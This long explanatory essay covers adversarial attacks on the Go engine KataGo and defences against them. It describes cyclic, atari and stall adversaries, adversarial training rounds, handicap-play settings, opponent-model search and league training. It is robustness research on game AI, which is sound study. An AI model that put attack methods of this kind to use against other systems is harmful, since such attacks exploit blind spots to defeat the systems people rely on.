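If the problem is that KataGo only plays itself, training it against a different opponent should help. Tseng and colleagues tried this over nine rounds, starting from the 2022 network that the original attack had beaten. In each round they trained KataGo to withstand the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. During its own training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the fixed adversary and the rest against itself.

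Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained with, and it also beat the earlier adversaries. But after the ninth round, the newly trained adversary won 59% of its games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits. Like all the earlier adversaries, it used a cyclic attack, but with a very small group inside the ring.

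The researchers also trained two new adversaries that had never played the versions from the middle rounds. The "atari adversary" leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning that the opponent can capture them on the next move. It won 81% of its games against the final KataGo at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train that KataGo. The "stall adversary", which passes on its first few moves, won 91% at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits the two adversaries won only 4% and 5%, so the nine rounds had made KataGo harder to attack when it searched more. The rounds also made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play, by an estimated 107 Elo points at 4,096 visits.

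A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* had predicted a different kind of failure. A network that can't recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in the top left corner, then forget this while learning to guard against them in the top right, and so on endlessly. KataGo didn't forget in this way, perhaps because its training data still included games from all the earlier rounds. It could still defend against each attack it had already met, but it then lost to a new variation.

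The final adversary also did well against the December 2023 network, which it had never played, winning 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two networks had trained on rings by different methods, one from hand-picked positions and the other against live attackers, but they shared a weakness. This makes it less likely that each attack merely exploits an accident of one network's training.

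The experiment is strong evidence against the simplest version of the self-play explanation, in which a few games against a different opponent would be enough to fix the blind spot. It is weaker evidence against the idea that KataGo needs a wide variety of opponents, because KataGo faced only one adversary in each round, and all the adversaries came from a single lineage and used similar attacks. Training the adversaries to find these attacks took 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, about 18 times as many as training KataGo to defend against them.

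Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding ways to train adversaries with less compute, so that KataGo can train against many more attacks. They also suggest finding training methods that generalise better, so that it needs fewer examples.

### The case against self-play

Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely remaining cause, because the engines with this weakness were all trained that way and the transformer experiment showed that the weakness does not require convolution. They suggest that an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way gives an engine little incentive to explore. Training may then settle on a method of judging groups that works in the engine's own games but fails on rings. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, says the cause might also lie in the strategy of Go itself.

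This is an argument by elimination, and it does not rule out every other cause. All the engines the researchers trained or attacked learned mainly by self-play, and there is no similarly strong engine trained another way to compare them with. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the common factor could instead be deep learning in general.

One of the transformer engine's losses supports the case against self-play. Ryan Li, a professional, beat it with an opening called the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that early versions of KataGo also misplayed. KataGo overcame this weakness by starting some of its training games from positions in the sequence. The transformer engine's training didn't include those starting positions, and it had the same weakness. In a second game Li agreed to avoid the opening, and the engine won. Engines of both designs therefore failed to learn the sequence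 from self-play when they seldom reached it by themselves.

However, large rings are also rare when humans play each other. Wu says that a notable example comes up in top professional games only every few years. A network trained only on human games would also have few examples of them to learn from, so it might develop the same weakness without ever playing a copy of itself.

Ladders suggest that some things are hard for these networks to compute even when they aren't rare, whoever the networks practise against. A ladder is a chase that runs diagonally across the board, with one player repeatedly escaping capture by a single move. Whether the chase succeeds depends on what is in its path, perhaps on the far side of the board. Ladders are often the first tactic beginners learn, but Wang and colleagues report that many engines misjudge them even with thousands of visits per move. KataGo avoids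 this because Wu wrote a separate program that works out ladders and gives the network the answer.

Self-play can explain why KataGo had so little practice with large rings in danger, but not why it needs so much more practice than a person does. The KataGo network that first lost to the cyclic attack had trained on 56.6 million games. If such rings appeared in 0.1% of them, Wu's upper limit, that would be almost 57,000 games. Wu thinks the true figure is much lower, but few humans have seen even a hundred such rings, and they still understand the danger.

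The blind spot most plausibly has several causes. Self-play seldom produces rings in danger, and the network learns a rule that works for nearly everything else. When it is later trained on examples of rings, it learns to handle them without learning the general rule. The same-player assumption partly explains the lack of practice, because a copy that doesn't know how to attack rings won't steer the game towards them. The assumption has much less to do with the failure to generalise.

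### KataGo's newer networks

The May 2024 network is the newest that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo started releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the team left them out because running them would have required changes to its software. The experiments described here therefore can't establish how well KataGo's larger networks resist cyclic attacks, or how well any network released since does, including KataGo's own transformers.

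The transformer that Tseng's team trained was vulnerable, so a change of design is probably not enough. But it was much weaker than KataGo and had no special training on rings, whereas KataGo's training had included ring positions for well over a year by May 2024. That training had already increased the compute needed for an attack. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that their adversary would have needed about 10,000 GPU-days to win 90% of its games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, more than four times the compute used for the whole original attack. However, the big adversary later succeeded with much less compute than this trend would suggest, so such estimates are a poor guide to how safe a network is.

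### Would an opponent model have helped?

In all these experiments, KataGo's search still chose the opponent's moves as if they were its own, even in the version that had trained against nine adversaries. A search that predicted the adversary's actual moves might have won some of the games KataGo lost.

In the games KataGo lost at its highest visit counts, its last chance to save the ring came about eight moves before the capture, and about four of those moves were the adversary's. Suppose KataGo's policy network gives each of those four a probability of 5% (an invented figure), and KataGo's own moves in between are the ones it would naturally play. If the search spreads its visits according to these probabilities, only one visit in 160,000 will follow the adversary's plan to the end. With an opponent model that gives each of the adversary's moves a probability of 90%, about two visits in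 three would. The search would then reach positions where the ring is about to be captured and the value network has usually stopped making the mistake, and it could look for a way to avoid them.

But the model would have to fit the opponent. Nine rounds of training prepared KataGo for particular attackers, and it still lost to the next one. A search that relied on predictions of an earlier attacker's moves could fail for the same reason. Tseng and colleagues mention updating the engine during an attack, while the adversary is still learning to beat it. That might work against a program that needs thousands of games to find a weakness, but it would be less useful against a person who has already learned the attack and plays only once.

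An opponent model would also leave the original error uncorrected. KataGo might defend a ring against an adversary that the model predicted would attack it, but still rate the same ring as safe against everyone else.

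## Playing weaker opponents: handicap games and KataGo's strength setting

A self-play engine evaluates a handicap game as it does any other, as though its opponent were a copy of itself. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo and lost the first game, even though the computer estimate early in that game had put his chance of winning at 99%, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap.

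A 99% chance of winning for the player with two stones may well be right when two copies of KataGo play each other, but it is a poor forecast when KataGo gives the stones to a person. As a rough comparison, the American Go teacher Nate Morse says in *go lives*, a 2026 interview by Lantz, that FineArt, another superhuman engine, wins about 90% of the casual games in which it gives professionals two stones.

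This pessimism does harm because it affects some moves more than others. When an engine puts its winning chance at 1%, its estimates for the sensible moves may differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, which is less than their error. The estimates also leave out how likely a weaker player is to make a mistake, which matters most in a handicap game.

### Slack moves and desperate moves

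AlphaGo played only to win and gave no weight to the margin. This led to two habits that puzzled human players. When ahead, it played "slack" moves that gave away points, and when far behind, it sometimes made threats that any competent player would answer.

Slack moves make sense for an engine that counts only wins. Suppose it is ten points ahead and has two options (the numbers are invented). One keeps all ten points but leaves a fight unresolved, and wins 98% of the time against a copy of the engine. The other gives up four points to end the fight, and wins 99% of the time. The engine chooses the second option, and it may make several such trades in a game and win by half a point.

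Giving up points while ahead does no harm as long as the engine's estimates are right. But the lead protects the engine from its own mistakes, and an engine that has let its lead shrink can lose the game by misjudging a single group. Slack moves also confuse people who study with the engine, who can't tell whether it had to give up the points or gave them up because they barely affected its estimated chance of winning.

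Desperate moves come from the way the search averages its results. Suppose the engine is ten points behind, with a 1% chance of winning if it plays normally. It could instead make a threat that costs it two points if the opponent gives the obvious answer, after which its chance is 0.8%. If the opponent ignored the threat, the engine would win 90% of the time. The search spends 99% of its visits on the obvious answer and 1% on ignoring the threat, so the average is

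0.99 × 0.8% + 0.01 × 90% ≈ 1.7%.

The threat now looks better than normal play, although a copy of the engine, like most amateurs, would almost never ignore it. The 1% reflects how the search explores, not how difficult the answer is for a person. Each threat and answer also takes two moves, which can push the engine's defeat deeper than the search reaches.

The best-known example is the fourth game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in March 2016. Lee's move 78 was a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, and DeepMind later said that AlphaGo's network had assigned it a probability of about one in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79. Its value network still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then made several moves that lost points, and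 it resigned after move 180.

Until about move 87 of that game, the AlphaGo network's estimate of the position was wrong, as KataGo's was with rings. After that the estimate was broadly right, but AlphaGo played bad moves because it had no good way to choose between losing ones. A person who was losing would usually try to keep the game close and wait for a mistake. AlphaGo did not, because it scored a loss by one point the same as a loss by fifty.

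Before KataGo, some programmers dealt with this by having their engines change komi during the game. An engine that was far behind would add points to its own score, which brought its estimated winning chance closer to 50% and made the differences between moves easier to see. But the engine was then aiming for a score that might not win the real game, and someone had to decide how many points to add.

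### Valuing the score as well as the win

KataGo's network predicts the final score, so the search can use it directly. In Wu's 2019 version, the value of finishing with a margin of x points is

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second is the reward for points, where b is the width of the board, normally 19, and c, which was 0.4 for most of the training, sets how much points matter. At the start of each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin the network currently predicts, so the reward depends on doing better or worse than that. Because the final score is uncertain, the program averages the second term over the range of scores the network predicts.

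Near x₀, one point is worth about 0.4 × (2/π) / 19 ≈ 0.013. Going from a certain loss to a certain win is worth 2, so a percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.02. KataGo therefore values one point at about two thirds of a percentage point of winning chance, or somewhat less when the final score is very uncertain.

That is enough to change both decisions above. The slack move gained one percentage point of winning chance but gave up four points on the board, which are worth about 2.6 percentage points, so KataGo rejects it. The desperate threat seemed to gain 0.7 percentage points but lost two points on the board, worth about 1.3 percentage points, so KataGo plays normally. In the interview with Lantz, Morse likewise says that KataGo is no longer slack, because it uses its estimate of the score when choosing moves.

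In the first example, this slightly lowers KataGo's chance of winning in return for a larger expected margin. Wu kept the reduction small by using a curve that flattens out, so that large but unlikely gains and losses have little effect on the engine's choice of moves.

In a handicap game, the reward for points lets the engine try to win back the handicap a point at a time, even when its chance of winning is close to zero. But KataGo predicts the score as if it were playing a copy of itself, so it still undervalues traps. Because the reward curve adds little for large, unlikely gains, it can even make KataGo avoid the risks that a player giving nine stones has to take.

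### Training with unequal search

Wu responded by changing the opponent that KataGo assumes it is playing. He announced the change in January 2020 in *KataGo new run*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, where he posts as lightvector. In a small share of KataGo's self-play games, one side now searches up to eight times as much as the other. The side with more search usually starts at a disadvantage because its opponent receives handicap stones or extra points. The network receives an additional input indicating which side has more search, and by how much.

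KataGo calls this number the playout doubling advantage, because it counts doublings. If the player to move makes N₁ visits and the opponent makes N₂,

d = log₂(N₁ / N₂).

Two equal players have d = 0. If one player uses 800 visits and the other 100, d is +3 for the stronger side and −3 for the weaker. By the KataGo project's rule of thumb, three doublings of visits are worth about 450 to 750 Elo, so the stronger side would win about 93% to 99% of games without a handicap.

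As lightvector describes, the network learns what the input means from the results of these games. The value output first learns that the side with more search wins more often than its position would suggest, then that this difference is larger in complicated positions, because reading further ahead helps little in simple ones. The search uses these values, so it steers toward complicated positions when playing the stronger side and simple ones when playing the weaker side. The policy then learns to imitate these choices for both sides.

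Both sides look for their best move, but the weaker side does so with fewer visits. The two also adapt to each other, with one learning to complicate the game while the other learns to keep it simple, and each has to succeed against the other's latest methods.

### What changes during a search

In a match, the operator can set the advantage directly, and KataGo can also assume one when it gives handicap stones. If KataGo is White and the setting is +3, the program gives the network an input of +3 for positions in the search where White is to move and −3 for those where Black is. The sign changes because the network evaluates the board from the point of view of the player to move. If the program used +3 throughout, the network would treat whoever was about to move as the stronger player, and its estimates would swing back and forth from one level of the tree to the next.

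The priors and values are different, but the rest of the search, including the selection rule and the backup, works as before. The value of a position is now an estimate of the result if a strong player and a weaker one played on from there. In the notation used earlier, the engine is estimating vᵖ𐞥 instead of vᵖ, where q is a copy with an eighth of the search.

An invented example shows how this can change White's move at the start of a two-stone game:

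| White's move | Winning chance against an equal copy | Winning chance against a copy with an eighth of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the corner | 1.2% | 15% |
| Leave the corner unsettled | 1.0% | 22% |

KataGo settles the corner when the setting is zero and leaves it open when the setting is +3. The 22% already allows for Black trying to simplify, because the priors and values at Black's turns come from the network with its input set to −3. Those priors and values favour solid replies, including some that give up a point or two to avoid a fight.

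In a match, the search looks for Black's best reply with all the visits available, whatever the setting is. As lightvector points out, the program cuts one side's visits only during training. If White sets a trap and the search finds the way out, the trap's value therefore falls. The assumed weakness enters only through the network's outputs, mainly its estimates of how play will go after the last position the search has reached. So the setting encourages positions that will remain difficult for a long time, and it shouldn't produce many simple traps.

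The change in style was visible within days. Earlier engines trained by self-play often began a handicap game by invading all four corners at the 3-3 point, three lines in from both edges, which takes the corner but settles the position quickly. The new version stopped doing this in handicap games but still favored the move in even ones. lightvector suggested that the move made the game too easy for a weaker opponent. He had the new version play people on the Go server OGS and posted a game in which it gave Black seven stones. One reader attributed Black's defeat to inefficient moves that slowly lost points, while another pointed to two outright blunders.

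KataGo later corrected the size of the effect on small boards, where KataGo's release notes call the new scaling "much more reasonable".

### A test between copies

In March 2020, Wu also used the setting to make KataGo treat an opponent who gave it stones as the stronger player. Until then, KataGo had played more aggressively when it gave stones, but had assumed that its opponent was its equal when it received them. Shortly before the change, a forum user called Vargo had run a series of games between two copies of KataGo. Vargo then repeated them with the new version playing Black. Black made 35 playouts per move in every game. The results are in *KataGo : How many stones ?* (2020).

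| White's visits per move | Black's handicap | Black's wins before the change | Black's wins after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 3 stones | 11 of 35 | 28 of 35 |
| 8,000 | 5 stones | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 8,000 | 3 stones | Not tested | 6 of 10 |

Black had the same network and the same small amount of search in both series. The only deliberate change was to its assumption about White, and this raised its win rate at three stones from 31% to 80%. Vargo called the tests unscientific, and ten games are too few to say much about the other two rows. But a difference that large over 35 games is very unlikely to be due to chance.

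The assumption didn't have to be accurate. White had about 46 times as much search as Black in the first row and 229 times as much in the others, far more than the factor of eight in training. Black only needed to treat White as stronger and use its lead to avoid trouble.

These were ideal conditions for the setting, because White really was a copy of Black with more search. The test can't show how well the setting works against people, but it does suggest that games between engines had exaggerated how many stones KataGo could give a professional. Wu made the same point in the thread, saying that a professional who receives stones already plays conservatively, while the old KataGo did not.

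### General strategies and "honest" play

Wu sees an advantage in using one network for both sides. If the stronger side discovers a specific trick that wins most of its games, the network soon learns to recognise and avoid it when playing the weaker side, and the trick stops working. The stronger side is left with a preference for kinds of positions in which extra search helps even though the opponent is trying to prevent it. Wu expects such general strategies to work better against unfamiliar opponents than memorised tricks would.

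He also finds it interesting that they carry over to people at all. Positions where KataGo makes more mistakes with less search tend to be positions where weaker humans make more mistakes too.

However, training removes any trick that a copy can learn to avoid, including tricks that would keep working against people for years. A teacher who gives a pupil nine stones relies on knowing, for example, which standard mistakes players of that level make and which threats they answer too timidly. KataGo's strength setting can't supply this knowledge, because no humans take part in the training games, and it doesn't adapt to the opponent during a game.

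Wu calls KataGo's training for weaker opponents relatively minor, and says that KataGo still plays too "honestly" and lacks knowledge of what weaker humans find hard. He thinks that in games with more than six handicap stones, strong amateurs and professionals are better than KataGo at beating players that much weaker than themselves. He bases this on watching such games, not on hard data, though few people have watched KataGo more closely. He says that anyone who wants to build a strong engine for handicap games against people should start with the millions of human games available online. KataGo's *Extra Networks* explains that a network trained on such games can estimate whether a player of a given rank would miss a move.

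Part of the problem is that the "weak" side in KataGo's unequal games is KataGo with few visits, which lightvector estimates still plays at the level of a very strong amateur or better. An amateur who needs nine stones is much weaker than any opponent in those games.

The weak side also differs from the strong side only in how far it reads ahead. People may differ from KataGo in almost the opposite way. Morse told Lantz that he thought Shin Jin-seo had read sequences better than KataGo in all three games of their match, but had been worse at judging the positions at the end of them, for instance whether one line left him ahead by seven points or another by nine. This is one teacher's opinion and would be hard to test. If he is right, an engine that treats its opponent as a shallow reader misses a top professional's main weakness.

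### Shin Jin-seo's match

The match took place in Seoul on 17, 19 and 21 July 2026. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, a high-end consumer model from 2020, and had 20 seconds per move. IT之家 reports that Shin had five hours, followed by one 30-second period of overtime. He played Black with two stones and a komi of half a point, which put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start.

KataGo won the first game when Shin resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). On move 3, KataGo had approached a corner from unusually far away. According to Morse, Shin said afterwards that he took this as a sign that KataGo would play to exploit him instead of playing the best moves. He started too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it and began a fight in the centre. His estimated winning chance started to fall after move 70, and by move 102 KataGo was ahead.

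In the second game, Shin tried to leave KataGo less space in which to catch up. He steered the lower right corner into the Flying Dagger, the long opening sequence that had beaten Tseng and colleagues' transformer engine, though he used it for a different reason. Each player's best moves in the sequence are well known, so he could play a large part of the game from memory. The sequence ran until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, and when it ended his estimated chance of winning was still 99%.

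Later, on move 160, Shin cut off some of White's stones in the centre. The cut was the reverse of a slack move, because it increased his lead from six points to eight but lowered his estimated winning chance from 99% to 98% by making the position more complicated. KataGo counterattacked, and the estimate dropped as low as 89% before Shin recovered. He won by 4.5 points after 290 moves and about 4 hours and 50 minutes. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes Shin's victory as the first by a professional over KataGo in an official game.

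Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points in 221 moves (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). He had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and secure territory, and *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) suggests that he did. There was no large battle in the middle of the board. From move 80 he attacked along the top, built a strong position towards the centre and turned it into territory. He then played the endgame cautiously, repeatedly counting the score.

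Shin gave up about seven points of his lead over the whole game, much of it deliberately. Morse describes this as trading part of his lead for a simpler position. Like AlphaGo, Shin played slack moves because a player who is well ahead benefits more from making the win certain than from gaining points. KataGo's weaker side learns a similar style from its training games.

Shin expected KataGo to be better than he was in complicated fights, so his strategy was to avoid them. According to 羊城晚报, strong players generally have to treat engines this way. When an engine starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, people assume that it has already worked out the consequences, which affects both their confidence and their choice of moves. Shin did not use the cyclic attack, which Morse thinks would no longer have worked in its best-known forms.

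The match result fits Wu's estimate that KataGo is about two stones stronger than the very best professionals under tournament time limits. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, like the professionals who play FineArt, he would win at least two games out of three less than 3% of the time. But Shin is well ahead of every other human player, and the FineArt games are casual and mostly played at a minute per move. Wu says that faster games favour the engine.

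### Was the strength setting on?

Press reports of the match give the hardware and time limits but don't mention the playout doubling advantage, and the other evidence is contradictory. Morse says that "some of those features" for handicap play were "tuned down a little bit" for the match. He also says the sponsors talked afterwards about turning the handicap mode on next time, which implies that it was off. However, he thought at first that KataGo's strange third move in game one showed that the setting was on, and he considers such a move possible but "astoundingly unlikely" with it off.

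His explanation of the second game also depends on the setting. He suggests that KataGo went along with the Flying Dagger because it predicted that a human would get lost in the complications, and could not account for Shin having memorised them. That would make sense if KataGo was modelling Shin as a player with less search. With the setting at zero, KataGo would have predicted that he would play the sequence as well as it would itself, so it would have had no basis for predicting mistakes.

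We therefore don't know whether KataGo was treating Shin as an equal or as a weaker player, so his victory is not evidence for or against the setting. A rematch may not settle the question either, because Morse says the sponsors might also let KataGo think during Shin's turns. If they change both that and the setting, nobody will be able to tell which change made the difference.

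## Training and searching with a different opponent in mind

KataGo's playout doubling advantage changes how much the imagined opponent searches, but that opponent still uses KataGo's network. To plan for a different player, an engine needs a separate prediction of that player's moves. It can use the prediction for the opponent's turns in the search, or it can train against other players so that its evaluations reflect how they play. Game programmers tried the first approach decades ago, with handcrafted evaluation functions.

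### Opponent-model search

In ordinary minimax search, the imagined opponent judges positions by the engine's own evaluation function. In 1993, two research groups, one in Haifa and one in Maastricht, independently proposed letting the opponent judge positions differently. Iida, Uiterwijk and van den Herik (1993), the Maastricht group, named the method in *Opponent-model search*.

Let V be the engine's evaluation function and W the one it believes the opponent uses. Both give scores from the engine's side, so the opponent wants low numbers. Write m(s) for the minimax value of position s using V, and w(s) for the minimax value using W. The opponent-model value o(s) combines the two, as Donkers (2003) sets out in *Nosce Hostem*, a doctoral thesis on the method:

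| Position s | Minimax value m(s) | Opponent-model value o(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine to move | Highest m among the next positions | Highest o among the next positions |
| Opponent to move | Lowest m among the next positions | The o of whichever next position has the lowest w |
| End of the search | V(s) | V(s) |

On the opponent's turn, the engine uses W to predict the opponent's reply and V to evaluate what that reply is worth to itself. If W and V are the same, o(s) equals m(s) everywhere, so minimax is the special case in which the opponent is a copy of the engine.

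Donkers gives a small example with scores on an arbitrary scale, where the engine wants a high score and the opponent a low one. The engine's first option is worth 7 under either method. Its second option allows two replies, which the engine scores at 8 and 6. The engine's model of the opponent scores them at 6 and 7, so the engine expects the first reply. Minimax values the second option at 6 and rejects it, while opponent-model search values it at 8 and plays it. This choice gains a point if the model is right and loses a point if the opponent scores the replies as the engine does.

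*Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) extends opponent-model search by letting the engine's model of its opponent contain a model of the engine, which can contain another model of the opponent, and so on. The search is minimax when there is no opponent model, and opponent-model search when there is one level of modeling.

The early results were modest. In an Othello experiment that Donkers describes, the program searched deeper than its opponent and predicted the opponent's moves without error, but its advantage over minimax search to the same depth was at most 4 per cent. By 2003, nobody had used the method in a tournament program, and Donkers concluded that it was less widely applicable than researchers had expected.

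Chess programmers did prepare for particular opponents, but in simpler ways. They chose openings that had given the opponent trouble before, and adjusted the "contempt factor", which sets how good or bad a position must look before the program will accept a draw.

### When to set a trap

Suppose an engine has a quiet move that gives it a 0.48 chance of winning, and a trap that gives it 0.40 if the opponent finds the refutation and 0.90 if not. A copy of the engine would find the refutation, so an engine that assumes a copy plays the quiet move. Against an opponent who misses the refutation with probability x, the trap is worth

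0.40 · (1 − x) + 0.90 · x = 0.40 + 0.50x.

If the opponent misses it 70% of the time, the trap is worth 0.75, far more than the quiet move's 0.48. If x is the chance that the opponent misses it, the two moves are equal when 0.40 + 0.50x = 0.48, which gives x = 16%. The engine therefore doesn't need a precise model of the opponent. Estimates of 30% and 90% both favor the trap, and an error changes the decision only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of 16%.

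The basic form of opponent-model search can't express a 70% chance, because its imagined opponent always makes the same choice. According to Donkers, Andrew Reibman and Bruce Ballard proposed an older method in 1983 that does use probabilities. The engine ranks the opponent's replies from best to worst by its own judgement and treats each one as less likely than the one above it by a fixed factor. The value of the position is the average of the replies' values, weighted by these probabilities.

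But this model is poorly suited to traps. It always makes the best reply at least as likely as any other, so with two replies the opponent can't miss the refutation more than half the time, and the trap is never worth more than 0.65. Real traps work because the wrong reply looks better than the right one, so Carmel and Markovitch define a trap position as one where the engine expects the opponent to overestimate a move. To recognise such positions, a model has to predict how the moves look to the opponent, not just how often the opponent errs.

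Peter Jansen studied a chess endgame in which a computer with perfect information defended a lost position against fallible humans. He limited how much value a program could give up to set a trap. In one of the approaches Donkers describes, the program may choose a move only if its true value is within a fixed amount of the best available. The trap above gives up 0.08 if the opponent refutes it, so with a limit of 0.05 the program would never play it, even against someone certain to fall for it.

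### Opponent models in AlphaZero-style training

*BRExIt* (Hernandez, Baier and Kaisers, 2022) adds an opponent model to the kind of training loop AlphaZero uses. The program plays its training games against fixed opponents instead of itself, and its network has an additional output that learns to predict the opponent's moves. The search takes its priors from the program's own policy on the program's turns and from the opponent model on the opponent's turns. The opponent model can be either the learned prediction or, if the researchers have access to it, the opponent's actual policy.

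The model supplies only the priors. The selection rule still moves towards the opponent's best reply, so with enough visits the search treats the opponent as a perfect player.

In the trap example, suppose the model gives the mistaken reply a prior of 0.7 and the refutation 0.3, and the search evaluates both correctly. With KataGo's exploration constant of 1.1, only about 18 of the first 600 visits to the trap go to the mistaken reply. The trap's average value falls to about 0.415, so the program plays the quiet move. The adversarial tree search that beat KataGo would value the trap at 0.75, because it keeps drawing replies from the victim's policy. Hernandez and colleagues considered committing to the model in a similar way but decided against it because the resulting strategies would be brittle, especially if the model was imperfect.

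As in the attack on KataGo, the opponent's habits also reach the search through the value network, which learns from games against that opponent.

Hernandez and colleagues tested the method in Connect4, where players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high and try to get four in a row. There were three training opponents: two fixed programs, and a mixed opponent that used one or the other at random in each game. Each version of the method had ten training runs of 48 hours against each opponent. The last column compares each version with ordinary training, in which the priors on both sides' turns come from the program's own policy:

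| How the program used the opponent model | Chance that a run ended with a higher win rate than an ordinary run |
|---|---|
| Opponent's actual policy in the search | Over 97% |
| Learned predictions in the search | About 90% |
| Learned predictions as a training target only | About 20% |

The ordinary version also trained against the fixed opponents, so the advantage in the first two rows comes from the model, not the choice of training games. The attack on KataGo did not show how much the modified search contributed, but in Connect4, at least, changing the search helps even when training already uses the right opponent.

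Learning to predict the opponent made the program worse unless the search used the predictions. This result, in the last row, is surprising because Wu had found that predicting the opponent's next move slightly improved KataGo's training.

The win rates measure how often each trained policy, playing without search, beats the opponent it trained against. Hernandez and colleagues didn't report how the policies did against other opponents, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model made the policies easier to exploit. They also used a single small game and a network with only about 27,000 parameters.

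Models trained only on the opponent's moves generally worked about as well as models trained on the opponent's full move probabilities. This is encouraging for play against people, because an engine can observe a person's moves but not their probabilities. However, each comparison used only six runs per group, so it could have detected only a large difference.

### KataGo's model of human players

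In July 2024, *New Human-like Play and Analysis* announced a second KataGo network that models human players and was trained on a large number of their games. The user selects a profile, and the network predicts how people who fit it would move. Some profiles represent amateur ranks, from 20 kyu (a novice) to 9 dan (a very strong amateur). Others imitate professionals of a given year from 1800 to 2023, or two players of different ranks who know about the difference.

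The human network normally runs alongside KataGo's main one. KataGo's documentation recommends imitating a player of a given rank by picking a move at random according to the human network's probabilities, without any search. Searching for even a few visits usually makes the program stronger than the rank it is imitating, because the search solves tactics that a weaker player would miss.

The release notes liken the network's predictions for top players to a "first instinct with no reading". The network therefore probably overestimates how often strong players fall for traps, because a player whose first instinct is wrong may still find the refutation after a minute's thought.

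An operator can also use the human network to choose the opponent's moves in KataGo's search. The documentation suggests these settings for handicap games and trick plays:

- On the opponent's turns in the tree, about 80% of visits choose a reply using the human network's probabilities, and the rest use KataGo's usual rule.
- All these visits count towards the averages, so the predicted mistakes change KataGo's estimate of its winning chances. (A separate option for reviewing games explores human moves without affecting the estimates.)
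- A further setting reduces the visits to replies that would cost the opponent around 25 percentage points of winning chance or more.
- KataGo's main network still evaluates the positions that the search reaches.

Suppose the human network predicts that a player of the opponent's rank will miss the refutation 70% of the time, and KataGo's usual rule always finds it. Leaving out the third setting, the trap is worth

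0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68,

and KataGo plays it. The miss rate at which the decision changes rises from 16% to 20%, because KataGo now allows for a strong reply on every turn. The third setting would lower the trap's value, since the mistaken reply costs the opponent 50 percentage points. It makes KataGo less willing to count on a huge blunder, which is prudent against a careful player but wastes opportunities against a beginner.

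The documentation presents this as an experiment that might not work, or might work "too" well and backfire. It also warns that the network may behave badly when the two players are more than nine ranks apart, because its training data included few such games. Handicap games usually give one stone per rank of difference, so the largest customary handicap, nine stones, is right at that limit, and the predictions are least reliable beyond it.

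The human network's estimates of who is winning are unreliable in handicap games too. White is usually the stronger player in the recorded games, and the network can't always separate White's greater strength from the position on the board. This is a good reason to use the main network for evaluation.

Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested how closely the network imitates people. They made its play more human-like by adjusting each move's probability according to its distance from the previous move, so the unadjusted network does not capture part of what makes human play predictable.

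A rank describes a group of players, so an engine has to learn about an individual opponent from the game in progress. Fujita (2022), in *AlphaDDA*, tried a simple form of this in Connect4 and Othello. One version of the program averages its evaluations of the last few positions and assumes during its search that the opponent will choose moves that keep the evaluation near that average. An opponent who has been losing badly should therefore keep playing badly. Fujita wanted to give people an even game, so the program plays worse against weak opponents. An engine designed to win could use the same kind of estimate to decide when to set traps.

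### Training against a population

None of these search methods tells an engine how to prepare for an opponent it has never met. Population training addresses this by replacing the single copy in self-play with a collection of different players. One version, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), dates from 2017. In a game like Go, where both players can draw on the same population, it repeats four steps:

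1. Play every strategy in the population against every other and record the results in a table.
2. Treat the table as a small game in its own right and find its equilibrium, the mixture of strategies that nothing in the population can beat on average.
3. Train a new strategy to score as highly as possible against that mixture.
4. Add the new strategy to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a PSRO population that starts with only rock first adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of those two is to play only paper, and the next strategy added is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, which nobody can exploit. PSRO reaches this equilibrium after adding two strategies, whereas fictitious play is still slightly exploitable after 10,000 rounds.

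*Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) explains that the mixtures converge to an equilibrium of the full game if steps 2 and 3 are exact. In Go, step 3 could only be approximate. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture as a whole, so the engine would have to pick one of its strategies at random for each game. An attacker who had found a blind spot in one strategy would win only when the engine picked it.

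AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related method called league training. As *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026) describes it, a league has three kinds of player:

- Main agents train against themselves and all earlier versions of the players in the league.
- Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents.
- League exploiters train against all earlier players, looking for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

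Like the adversary that beat KataGo, a main exploiter only has to expose its opponent's weaknesses and doesn't have to be good at the game in general. The main agents it plays against can then learn to fix those weaknesses.

Exploiters also correct the value network. In an earlier example, a large group survived in 99.99% of self-play games because neither copy had learned to attack it. If one in ten of the training games that reached such a position came from exploiters that always captured the group, its survival rate would fall to about 90%. Training would then lower the network's confident evaluation, which would no longer match the training data.

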